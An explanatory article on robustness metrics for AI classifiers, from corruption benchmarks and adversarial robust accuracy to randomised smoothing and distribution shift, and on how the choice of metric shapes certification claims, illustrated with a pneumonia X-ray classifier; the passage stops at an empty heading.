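# Choosing robustness metrics for AI systems, and how the choice affects certification

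## What a robustness metric is and what a certificate claims

A robustness metric is a number that describes how well an AI system keeps working when its inputs or surroundings change. Developers use these metrics to compare systems, and assessors use them to judge whether a system meets a technical or legal requirement, but the same number can mean very different things.

Suppose a company sells an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) that labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and advertises it as 90% robust. The company may mean that the classifier labels 90% of blurred X-rays correctly. It may mean that the classifier keeps 90% of the accuracy it had on sharp X-rays, which is a lower bar, or that 90% of its answers stay the same after blurring, whether right or wrong. The figure may also come from a test without blur, in which an engineer tried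 to fool the classifier and failed nine times out of ten. A hospital whose old scanner produces blurry X-rays can't tell from the 90% figure whether it can use the product.

### What must stay stable, and against what

Researchers use the word "robustness" loosely. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of the field, found the notion ill-defined. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) collected meanings that range from accuracy on unseen test images to resistance to attacks. These meanings share the idea of stability, which the paper splits into two questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what. Once both are answered, robustness is a system's ability to keep a stated level of performance under stated changes to its inputs or operating conditions.

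*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) gives a stricter definition of robustness with four terms. The target is what should stay stable, usually performance in real use. The modifier is what changes, for instance the mix of X-rays that reaches the classifier. The domain is the range of changes that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target is robust if no change within the domain moves it further than the tolerance allows, so good results under most changes do not make up for a collapse under one. The right tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less movement in a tool for clinical decisions than in a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

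Leaving out the domain causes problems. Tamponi and colleagues report that a technical report on neural networks from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, since adopted in Europe, describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". Taken literally, only a useless system can do that. Hornischer (2026) proves a version of this in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*. An X-ray that the classifier labels "pneumonia" can be altered in tiny steps until it becomes the X-ray of a healthy patient. If no tiny step may change the label, the last image must have the same label as the first. A classifier that is stable everywhere therefore gives every X-ray the same answer.

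In its simplest form, the proof assumes that such a chain of realistic pictures exists. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) assumes instead that pictures with different labels lie clearly apart, and concludes that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Which assumption holds depends on the pictures. Hornischer's seems closer to the truth for chest X-rays, where there is a gradual range between health and mild disease, and some patients near the border will always get an answer that a small change to the image could flip.

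Changes also differ in where they come from. Natural robustness is robustness to changes that nobody designed to cause errors, such as noise, blur or a new scanner. Many of these are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was developed on and the data it receives in use. Freiesleben and Grote cite an older system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that did as well as specialist doctors in development but could not grade many of the images in clinics in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Adversarial robustness is robustness to changes deliberately designed to cause errors. For example, an attacker might add noise that no doctor can see so that a classifier labels a mole as a malignant tumour. A few cases fall in between, such as when people make small transactions to raise their credit score. They want a loan, and the lender's errors are a by-product. Freiesleben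 and Grote discuss such shifts under a separate heading.

A classifier's good result against attacks is weak evidence of how it will perform on data from a new source, and vice versa, even when both results are reported with the same measure. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies that used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. In the kidney cancer study, researchers ran six attacks against their classifier, each at three strengths. In the tuberculosis study, researchers trained their classifier on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and then tested it on American ones. Both groups used the same measure to report how well the classifier separated sick from healthy cases before and after the change.

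The classifier is also only one part of the system the hospital buys. Other software fetches the X-ray, resizes it, passes it to the model and displays the answer, and a fault at any step can spoil a result that the model would have got right. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines robustness for the whole system, as the difference in correctness after a disturbance to the data, the learning program or the software framework. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that, because components can fail through their interactions, it is hard to tell whether testing the model alone is enough to judge the system.

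### The five parts of a metric

Suppose the company now publishes its results. It took 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia, and altered each one in three ways.

| Version of the X-rays | Correct labels out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 950 |
| With added noise | 930 |
| Blurred | 920 |
| Altered to look like an older scanner's | 850 |

The average over the three altered versions is 900, and that is the advertised 90%. The company made five choices to arrive at it.

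The performance measure chosen here is accuracy, the share of correct labels. Suppose that 60 of the 150 errors in the last row are missed pneumonias. The classifier then finds only 40 of the 100 sick patients on the older scanner, although its accuracy there is still 85%. A program that always answers "no pneumonia" would score 90% in every row without finding a single sick patient. Recall, the share of true cases that a system finds, would reveal this failure. Precision, the share of a system's positive answers that are right, suits some other tasks better. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that picks out safe videos for children, where losing some harmless videos is better than letting a harmful one through. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that accuracy and similar task scores lack a theoretical justification as measures of robustness.

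The next parts of a robustness metric are the perturbations, which are the changes the test applies, and the perturbation budget, which is the largest change it allows in some stated unit. Saying "noise" without giving its strength is as uninformative as saying "90% robust" without naming the test. The unit matters too. Many attack tests add up how much each pixel changes, so a slightly rotated X-ray can count as a huge change even though any doctor would read it the same way. For text, Tamponi and colleagues list typos, word substitutions and changes of style, and there is no obvious way to compare the size of those changes with the amount of blur in a picture.

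The company also chose to look for failures by adding random noise once to each image. An attacker would search for a noise pattern of the same strength that flips the label, typically with the same kind of mathematics that developers use to train the network, and would find failures that random noise almost never hits. Even a thorough search that finds no failures proves little, since a better one may succeed. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes an arms race in which each new defence seemed to meet an attack that defeated it. A score from an attack test is therefore an upper limit on how well the system would do against the worst possible attacker, and a stronger attack gives a tighter limit.

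The aggregation rule turns many results into one number. The company averaged the results from the three conditions and got 90%. Reporting the worst condition would have given 85%, and dividing the average by the accuracy on the original X-rays would have given about 95%. A stricter rule would count a patient only if the classifier gets all three altered versions right. That figure would be between 70% and 85%, depending on how many of the errors fall on the same patients, which the table doesn't show.

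Last, the company chose the test data. Freiesleben and Grote describe a pneumonia classifier that owed its good results partly to irrelevant marks in the X-rays, such as hooks at the edges of the images. Adding noise to X-rays from the same hospitals would have left the hooks in place. X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data would have made a much harder and less misleading test.

To turn a metric into a pass or a fail, someone has to set an acceptance threshold, the value that the metric must reach. With a threshold of 88%, the company's classifier passes on average accuracy but fails on accuracy in the worst condition, even though the X-rays and the errors are the same. Owotogbe and colleagues also mention thresholds that limit the change in the output or the probability of error. The law does not always set a threshold. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate"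 level of robustness but gives no figure.

### From a number to a certificate

Once all these choices are written down, the advertisement can become a robustness claim, which states what stays stable, under which conditions and to what threshold. For example, an outsider could check, and could find false, the claim that on 1,000 X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data, this version of the classifier finds at least 90 of every 100 pneumonias under each of three listed changes, at listed strengths, with noise drawn at random.

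Certification is a formal decision that a system meets set requirements. In outline, it needs a claim, evidence for the claim, an assessor who weighs the evidence, and a decision. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, uses the broader term "conformity assessment" for demonstrating that something, such as a product, system or claim, fulfils specified requirements. It also notes that requirements can be "detailed or general". This matters for robustness because a detailed requirement may specify the metric, while a general one leaves someone to choose it before the assessment can begin.

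Tests supply part of the evidence for an audit, and people often confuse the two. A test produces observations, such as 850 correct labels out of 1,000. Owotogbe and colleagues define an audit as a judgement on whether the available evidence is adequate for the claim, and the auditor must state the scope of that judgement. An auditor can accept every number in the company's table and still reject the claim because the hospital uses a scanner unlike any in the test. Auditors also have different levels of access. Some can only submit X-rays and read the answers, others can inspect the model's internal parameters, and others get the development records, including the company's own test results. Owotogbe and colleagues built their list of audit requirements from 74 studies and showed it to 128 practitioners, who mostly agreed with it, but nobody has yet tried it in real audits.

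The assessor may be the provider (the organisation that develops the system and places it on the market), a customer, or an independent third party. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, an outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as the provider rather than an independent third party. NIST, the US standards agency, says in a presentation that even an independent assessor has a financial interest in the assessment, though not in the sale.

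A public statement follows the decision. Strictly speaking, a provider's own statement is a declaration, and only a third party certifies; IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former international forum of accreditation bodies, gives that definition. Here "certification" covers both, because some rules for AI accept a provider's own assessment, and who picks the metric matters at least as much in those cases. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the ISO/IEC note that such a statement does not by itself give a legal guarantee. The statement can also become outdated, since a new model version or a new group of patients may make earlier test results irrelevant.

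### The other meaning of "certified"

Machine-learning researchers use "certified" differently. By "certified robustness" they mean a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a given budget changes an output. Researchers value it because the proof holds against every attack within the budget, including those nobody has invented yet. Some methods trace all permitted changes through the network. Others add random noise to many copies of the input and take a vote among the outputs, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability rather than certainty.

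The guarantee usually concerns one input at a time. For example, it may establish that the label for one X-ray stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a set amount, but it does not establish that the label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, which earns the guarantee every time but is worthless. A program that always answers "no pneumonia" would therefore earn the guarantee for every X-ray. An X-ray that an attacker has already altered can also earn the guarantee, which then proves that the wrong label is stable. The proof usually does not cover changes outside the set limit, such as rotations.

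Cullen and colleagues suggest that today's guarantees may offer more "security theater" than security. That criticism is fair for a system in use, where nobody knows the right label in advance, but less fair for a test set, where testers know the labels and can count only the X-rays that are both correctly labelled and provably stable. This count is a good robustness metric and can serve as evidence in a certification. But it involves no assessor and no decision, and a buyer who reads "certified robust" on a data sheet could easily assume there had been both.

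The company with the X-ray classifier made every choice behind its 90% figure itself, and it could give a reason for each. Can one metric serve every system, so that no company has to choose? If not, who should choose, and what stops them from picking a metric because their system passes it?

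## The main families of robustness metric

Most robustness metrics for classifiers belong to one of six families. They differ in the changes a tester makes, in how hard the tester looks for errors, and in whether the final number is an average, a worst case or a probability. In their formulas, $x$ is an input such as an X-ray, $y$ is its correct label, $f(x)$ is the label the classifier gives it, and $\delta$ is a perturbation, so $f(x+\delta)$ is the label after the change.

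### Accuracy under fixed corruptions

The simplest approach is to damage the test images in fixed ways and count the errors. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used test of this kind. It consists of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, altered by 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity.

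Some corruptions are harder than others for every classifier. To keep the hard ones from dominating the average, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an older neural network. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

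The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7%, and its scores on individual corruptions ranged from 57% for brightness changes to 89% for a blur like frosted glass.

A classifier can get a low mCE just by being accurate in general, even if corruption hurts it badly. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the errors on clean images first:

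$$\text{Relative } CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The two versions can give opposite results. Suppose the company with the X-ray classifier compares it with an older product, testing each change at only one severity.

| X-rays | Company's errors | Older product's errors | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
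| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5% | 10% | | |
| With added noise | 7% | 12% | 58% | 100% |
| Blurred | 8% | 14% | 57% | 75% |
| Altered to look like an older scanner's | 15% | 16% | 94% | 167% |
| Mean of the three changes | | | 70% | 114% |

The company's classifier scores clearly better than the older product on mCE but worse on relative mCE, because it loses more accuracy when the X-rays change. A hospital choosing between the two should care more about mCE, since the company's classifier makes fewer errors in every row. Relative mCE is more useful to someone who knows only the accuracy on clean images and wants to know how far to trust that figure. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same conflict. mCE fell a lot from AlexNet to the ResNets, but relative mCE did not improve, and they took this as a sign that robustness in itself had declined.

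The choice of reference classifier also affects the result. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, and *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses a ResNet-18 instead of AlexNet, with 19 corruptions instead of 15. That paper points out that the reference can't change the order of classifiers on any single corruption. However, it can change their order on the average. Suppose classifier A errs on 10% of noisy images and 30% of blurred ones, and classifier B on 20% and 18%. Against a reference that errs on 40% of both, B has the lower mCE, at 47.5% to A's 50%. Against a reference that errs on 20% of noisy images and 60% of blurred ones, A's mCE is still 50% but B's is 65%.

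Two mCE figures are comparable only if they use the same reference and corruptions, and often they don't. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), for example, reports an mCE averaged over four separate collections of corrupted images. An average also hides single failures. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which adapts mCE to forecasts made from faulty sensor data, warns that a method can lower the average error but still leave one severe failure.

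Another weakness of a fixed list of corruptions is that developers can train for it. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this, and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that training on ImageNet-C can make a network good at handling only those corruptions. Other researchers responded with a new set of ten corruptions. The list can also be too harsh. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes an argument that tests like ImageNet-C underestimate robustness in many applications. This seems right for X-rays, because ImageNet-C includes corruptions such as snow that don't affect them. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps the mCE formula but chooses the corruptions to suit the domain.

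Hendrycks and Dietterich also proposed a metric that ignores the correct label. They made short sequences in which a picture changes a little from frame to frame, for instance by tilting. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the classifier changes its answer. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames it is

$$FP=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j^{(i)})\neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\right]$$

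where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For noise, they compare each frame with the clean original instead. The flip probability is useful for video, where a flickering answer is a fault in itself, but a program that always answers "no pneumonia" gets a perfect score of 0.

### Accuracy under attack

Nobody chooses the corruptions in ImageNet-C to fool a particular classifier. Against an attacker, the relevant figure is what Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, call robust accuracy: the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget $\varepsilon$,

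$$RA(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for all }\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\right]$$

The size $\|\delta\|$ has two common definitions. The $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest change to any pixel value. The $\ell_2$ size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8.

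Computing robust accuracy exactly is generally intractable, so testers estimate it by running attacks. A common one, projected gradient descent, uses the network's internal parameters to work out which small change to each pixel would push the network furthest towards an error. It takes a small step in that direction, trims the result to keep it within the perturbation budget, and repeats.

Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 X-rays correctly, and an attack then flips 30 of those 95 labels. The tested robust accuracy is 65%. Anyone can confirm the 30 failures by running the classifier on the altered X-rays, but a better attack might flip some of the remaining 65 labels, so 65% is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. If the attack uses a badly chosen step size or too few steps, the tested accuracy will be high even for a classifier that is easy to fool.

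Testers can also drop the fixed budget and look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer to a wrong one:

$$\rho(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq y\}$$

Suppose that for five X-rays, the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's output is 1, 3, 6, 10 and 20 steps of pixel value. Robust accuracy at a budget of 8 steps is then 40%, since only two of the five need a larger change. These distances are more informative than the 40% because they also give the robust accuracy at every other budget. Their average is 8 steps, but one very stable X-ray accounts for half of their sum, so the median of 6 is a fairer summary. A weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is, because it finds larger perturbations than the smallest ones that work. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, which is also common for language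 models.

AutoAttack is a package of four attacks with no settings for the tester to tune. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and differ in how they measure progress towards an error. The third looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth uses only the classifier's outputs. Each attack runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break, so an input counts as robust only if it survives all four.

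Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard, around AutoAttack. They fixed the budgets at 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) or 0.5 ($\ell_2$) for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of tiny images in 10 and 100 classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. They run the evaluation themselves instead of accepting developers' figures. They exclude classifiers whose answers to the same input vary at random, that solve an optimisation problem for each input, or that give gradient-based attacks no direction to follow. These designs often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable, and if anyone finds a better attack, the leaderboard also lists the lower figure.

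On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, a network with an added component called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. An attack adapted to that component lowers the score to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network now in first place. On the CIFAR-100 list, an adapted attack lowers a MeanSparse network's score from 44.78% to 42.25%. Even a strong standard attack can therefore overstate robustness by about two percentage points on networks that meet all the rules.

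Researchers still treat AutoAttack as the standard in 2026, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness. However, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that the leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024 and that its image collections had not changed for years. The leaderboard is still good for comparing training methods, but it is a poor guide to the products now on the market.

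A robust accuracy figure also doesn't show how much accuracy a network has lost on unaltered images. Developers usually make networks robust by training them on attacked images, which tends to lower their accuracy on ordinary ones. Bunzel found that all 186 RobustBench networks were on average 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary networks, depending on the image collection and the attack budget. They were 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design, although about half of these comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. A hospital that faces no attackers would lose accuracy without gaining any benefit.

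The perturbation budget can affect robust accuracy as much as the choice of classifier. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for one network design on CIFAR-10. With one training method, robust accuracy is 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. On CIFAR-100, two training methods are close at 8/255, with 22.68% and 23.78%, but at 32/255 one falls to 0% and the other to 4.13%. Results at a single budget would not have shown this change. Croce and colleagues accept that robustness to small perturbations is necessary but not sufficient.

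### Mathematical guarantees

An attack can show that a classifier fails, and a proof can show that it doesn't. Formal verification treats the network as a set of equations. If $z_c(x)$ is the score that the network gives to label $c$, the verifier tries to prove that the correct label keeps the highest score under every perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left(z_y(x+\delta)-\max_{c\neq y}z_c(x+\delta)\right)>0$$

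Exact methods settle the question for each input but, as Croce and colleagues note, do not scale to large networks. Methods that need less computation calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each part of the network can take. If a pixel has the value 0.5 and may change by up to 0.1, its range is 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose two units in the network both copy this pixel and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the two ranges gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this overestimation grows, and the proof can fail for an X-ray even when no allowed perturbation would change its classification.

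The share of inputs that are both correctly labelled and proven stable is therefore a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. If a verifier proves that 40% of X-rays are correctly labelled and stable, and the best attack leaves 65% correctly labelled, worst-case accuracy is between 40% and 65%. Croce and colleagues say that the lower limits are often far too low, especially when developers did not train the network with verification in mind, so their leaderboard, RobustBench, uses only attacks. Developers can submit verifiable networks, but the leaderboard's documentation refers readers who want verified robustness to other work.

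Randomised smoothing is the method that takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, so it needs no analysis of the network's internals. The noise is independent for every pixel and follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues published the following guarantee in 2019: no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ size below $R$ can change the answer, where

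$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)=-1.28$. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$,

$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\left(1.28-(-1.28)\right)=0.25\times2.56\approx0.64$$

The formula works because a perturbation moves the centre of the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a small move leaves most of the cloud where it was. A perturbation of size $r$ can lower the top label's probability to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$ and raise the runner-up's to no more than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$. In the example, both bounds reach 50% when $r$ is 0.64, and beyond that the runner-up could win the vote. The radius would have been 1.16 if 99% of the copies had agreed,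 and 0.13 if only 60% had.

A radius of 0.64 allows only a small change to an image. In a grey X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an attacker could change a single pixel by 0.64, nearly two-thirds of the way from black to white. Spread evenly over all the pixels, the same budget allows a change of less than 0.003 each, or about three quarters of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Moving the whole image sideways by one pixel would normally exceed the radius.

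The tester also has to estimate $p_A$ from a limited number of copies. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the tester can claim with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 1.9 when $\sigma=0.5$. More noise gives a larger radius for the same level of agreement but makes the images harder to classify. The guarantee covers only the classifier that takes the vote, so a company that certifies it but ships the bare network to save computing time has no guarantee. RobustBench's rule against random classifiers would also keep such a system off its leaderboard.

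The average radius over a test set is a poor summary because it includes inputs that the model labels wrongly but stably. Reporting the share of correctly labelled inputs whose radius reaches a stated size avoids this problem.

### Probabilistic robustness

Under a worst-case metric, one bad perturbation anywhere within the budget is enough to make an input count as a failure. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the classifier is right after a random perturbation:

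$$PR=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr_{\delta\sim D}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

Here $D$ is a distribution that describes how likely each perturbation is. The tester draws perturbations from $D$, applies them and counts the correct labels.

Suppose that for every input, 1 in 10,000 perturbations causes an error. Worst-case accuracy is then 0, because every input has at least one bad perturbation, while probabilistic robustness is 99.99%. Both figures are correct. If the perturbations come from random noise in the scanner, a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day will see one such error about every 50 days, and the worst-case figure is needlessly alarming. If an attacker can search for the bad perturbations, every X-ray is at risk, and the 99.99% figure is useless.

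Hendrycks and Dietterich make the same distinction between average-case and worst-case performance. They define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur about as often as they do in the world. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C is therefore a kind of probabilistic robustness, under the assumption, wrong for most users, that snow, blur and all the other corruption types are equally common at all five severities.

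Rare errors are also hard to measure. If the tester tries 100 random perturbations on each input in this example, 99% of the inputs will show no error. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate around one input is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs to try about 30,000 perturbations without an error. For a test set of 1,000 X-rays, this comes to 30 million runs, which is feasible for a small classifier but takes a lot of compute for a large model.

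Some versions set a tolerance and report the share of inputs whose error probability stays below it. With a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the classifier in the example scores 100%, and with a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 it scores 0%. An average of 99.99% can also arise if the classifier is right under every perturbation for 9,999 patients and wrong under every perturbation for one. A second X-ray would not help that patient, whereas in the example the classifier would almost certainly be right on a second one.

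Randomised smoothing uses the difference between the two cases. If the errors are rare and scattered, a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input corrects them. If the perturbations in the example are Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.5$, then $p_A$ is 0.9999, and the voting classifier's prediction is guaranteed not to change within a radius of about 1.86 around every input.

### Performance under distribution shift

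Artificial noise and blur are substitutes for the changes in data that occur when a system moves to a new place. It is more direct to collect new data and measure performance on it. The basic metric is accuracy on the new data, $A_{\text{new}}(f)$, often reported with the drop from accuracy on the original test data, $A_{\text{old}}(f)-A_{\text{new}}(f)$.

A drop in accuracy on shifted data is easy to misread because the new data can differ in difficulty as well as in style. ImageNet-R is a collection of 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other artistic versions of objects in 200 ImageNet classes. These works have no matching photographs, so *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes as the baseline. The measured drop therefore depends partly on how hard those photographs are to classify. Accuracy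 can also change because the mix of cases changes. A program that always answers "no pneumonia" is 90% accurate where one patient in ten has pneumonia and 98% accurate at a screening centre where one in fifty does, so it would appear to improve under the shift.

Worst-group accuracy divides the new data into groups and reports the lowest result:

$$A_{\text{worst}}(f)=\min_{g}A_g(f)$$

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of 600 X-rays correctly at one hospital, 92% of 300 at a second and 70% of 100 at a third. Its overall accuracy is 91.6%, and its worst-group accuracy is 70%. The lower figure shows the failure at the third hospital, but it is less certain. With only 100 X-rays, the true value could easily be anywhere between 60% and 79%. Worst-group accuracy also depends on which groups the evaluator chooses. If the failure affects one model of scanner that all three hospitals use, a split by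 hospital may not show it.

More accurate classifiers usually do better on new data too, so a good result there may come from general accuracy. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed effective robustness to separate the two. First the tester measures many ordinary classifiers on both the old and the new data and fits a trend $\beta$, which predicts accuracy on the new data from accuracy on the old. Effective robustness is how far a classifier lies above that trend:

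$$ER(f)=A_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\left(A_{\text{old}}(f)\right)$$

Suppose ordinary X-ray classifiers with 90% accuracy at their home hospital get 80% at a new one, and those with 95% at home get 86%. Classifier A gets 95% at home and 86% at the new hospital, so its effective robustness is 0. Classifier B gets 90% and 84%, so its effective robustness is 4 points. A researcher would want to study B, because something in its design or training makes it lose less accuracy at the new hospital. The new hospital should still buy A, because it classifies more X-rays correctly there.

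The trend also depends on which classifiers the tester counts as ordinary, and a weak set of them makes every newcomer look good. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* fits such a trend to forecasting models, with logarithms of squared errors in place of accuracies. To judge an added training method, it uses the simpler relative robustness instead, which compares the same model with and without the method on the changed data:

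$$RR=A_{\text{new}}(f_{\text{with}})-A_{\text{new}}(f_{\text{without}})$$

The forecasting version uses the difference in average error. It doesn't need a trend, but a positive value shows only that the method helped, and the model may still be poor.

### How far the model itself can change

A doctor reading one result cares less about the model's overall accuracy than about whether that result is right. In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) proposed a metric for single predictions. It measures how much one can alter the model, with the input fixed, before the prediction changes. The idea is that a model trained on little data, or on data that differ from those in use, is probably somewhat wrong, so a reliable prediction should stay the same under a somewhat different model.

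Their method applies to classifiers that estimate a joint probability, which is how likely each combination of a label and a set of patient features is. They replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the model's probability distribution with the most damaging distribution possible, and look for the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the predicted label no longer has the highest probability. If $d$ is the gap between the joint probabilities of the most likely and second most likely labels, the answer is

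$$\varepsilon_{\text{glob}}=\frac{d}{1+d}$$

If the model assigns a joint probability of 0.03 to "pneumonia" and this patient's features, and 0.01 to "no pneumonia" and the same features, the difference $d$ is 0.02. Replacing about 2% of the distribution is then enough to change the prediction. A second version alters each component of the model separately by the same share.

Detavernier and De Bock tested both versions on generated data with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent once the label is known. They trained it on sets of only 25, 50 or 100 examples, with varying amounts of distribution shift, and sorted 1,000 test cases from most to least robust. Accuracy was higher among the most robust predictions, as it should be. With little data or a strong shift, the metric sorted the cases better than five common measures of uncertainty. This is early evidence,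 because they used only generated data and one very simple model.

For data with continuous features, such as blood pressure, the 2025 formula typically gives values of zero. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, replaced it with one that needs only the probabilities a classifier assigns to the labels of a given input. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest, then

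$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{p_1}$$

With $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.1$, $r$ is about 0.89. The ratio $p_1/p_2$ is 9, so any other model gives the same label if its odds between any two events differ from the original model's by a factor of less than 9. With $p_1=0.6$ and $p_2=0.4$, $r$ falls to 0.33 and the factor falls to 1.5.

In tests on 15 public datasets, Lassance and De Bock used $r$ to decide, case by case, which of two classifiers to trust. One of their two strategies beat the best single classifier on 11 datasets, and on 12 after they corrupted 5% of the labels in the training and validation data. However, the gains were tiny, and all 11 in the first experiment were below 0.2 percentage points.

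The formula also gives high scores to confident predictions, whether or not the confidence is justified, as Lassance and De Bock acknowledge. A classifier that assigns 99.9% probability to each answer it gives scores near 1 on all of them, including the wrong ones. With many labels, the score can be high even when the top probability is low. If a classifier gives one disease 20% and each of at least 40 others no more than 2%, $r$ is at least 0.9, although by the model's own estimate the answer is probably wrong. The metric could help a hospital decide which X-rays to send to a doctor for a second look, but it can't replace a test of the whole system on altered or new data.

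### The families compared

The families of metric differ in the access and the amount of work they need, which often decides what an outside assessor can check. In the table, "outputs" means the tester can submit inputs and read the labels, and "internals" means the tester can access the network's parameters.

| Family | Question answered | Access needed | Cost | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
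| Accuracy under fixed corruptions | How many errors do these listed kinds of damage cause? | Outputs | Low | Taking the list for all the damage that occurs in use |
| Accuracy under attack | How many inputs survive this search for errors? | Internals for most strong attacks | Medium to high | Taking survival for proof |
| Formal verification | For which inputs can no perturbation within the budget change the label? | Internals | Very high for large networks | Taking a failed proof for a real failure |
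| Randomised smoothing | Within what radius is the vote certain to stay the same? | Outputs for many noisy copies | High for every input | Applying the guarantee to the network without the vote |
| Probabilistic robustness | How often does a random perturbation cause an error? | Outputs | High when errors are rare | Relying on it against attackers |
| Performance under distribution shift | How well does the system do on new data or in its weakest group? | Outputs and newly labelled data | Mostly the cost of collecting data | Blaming the shift for a drop that comes from harder cases |
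| Change to the model | How wrong could the model be before this prediction changes? | A probability for each label | Very low | Trusting an overconfident model |

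## Can one metric serve all systems?

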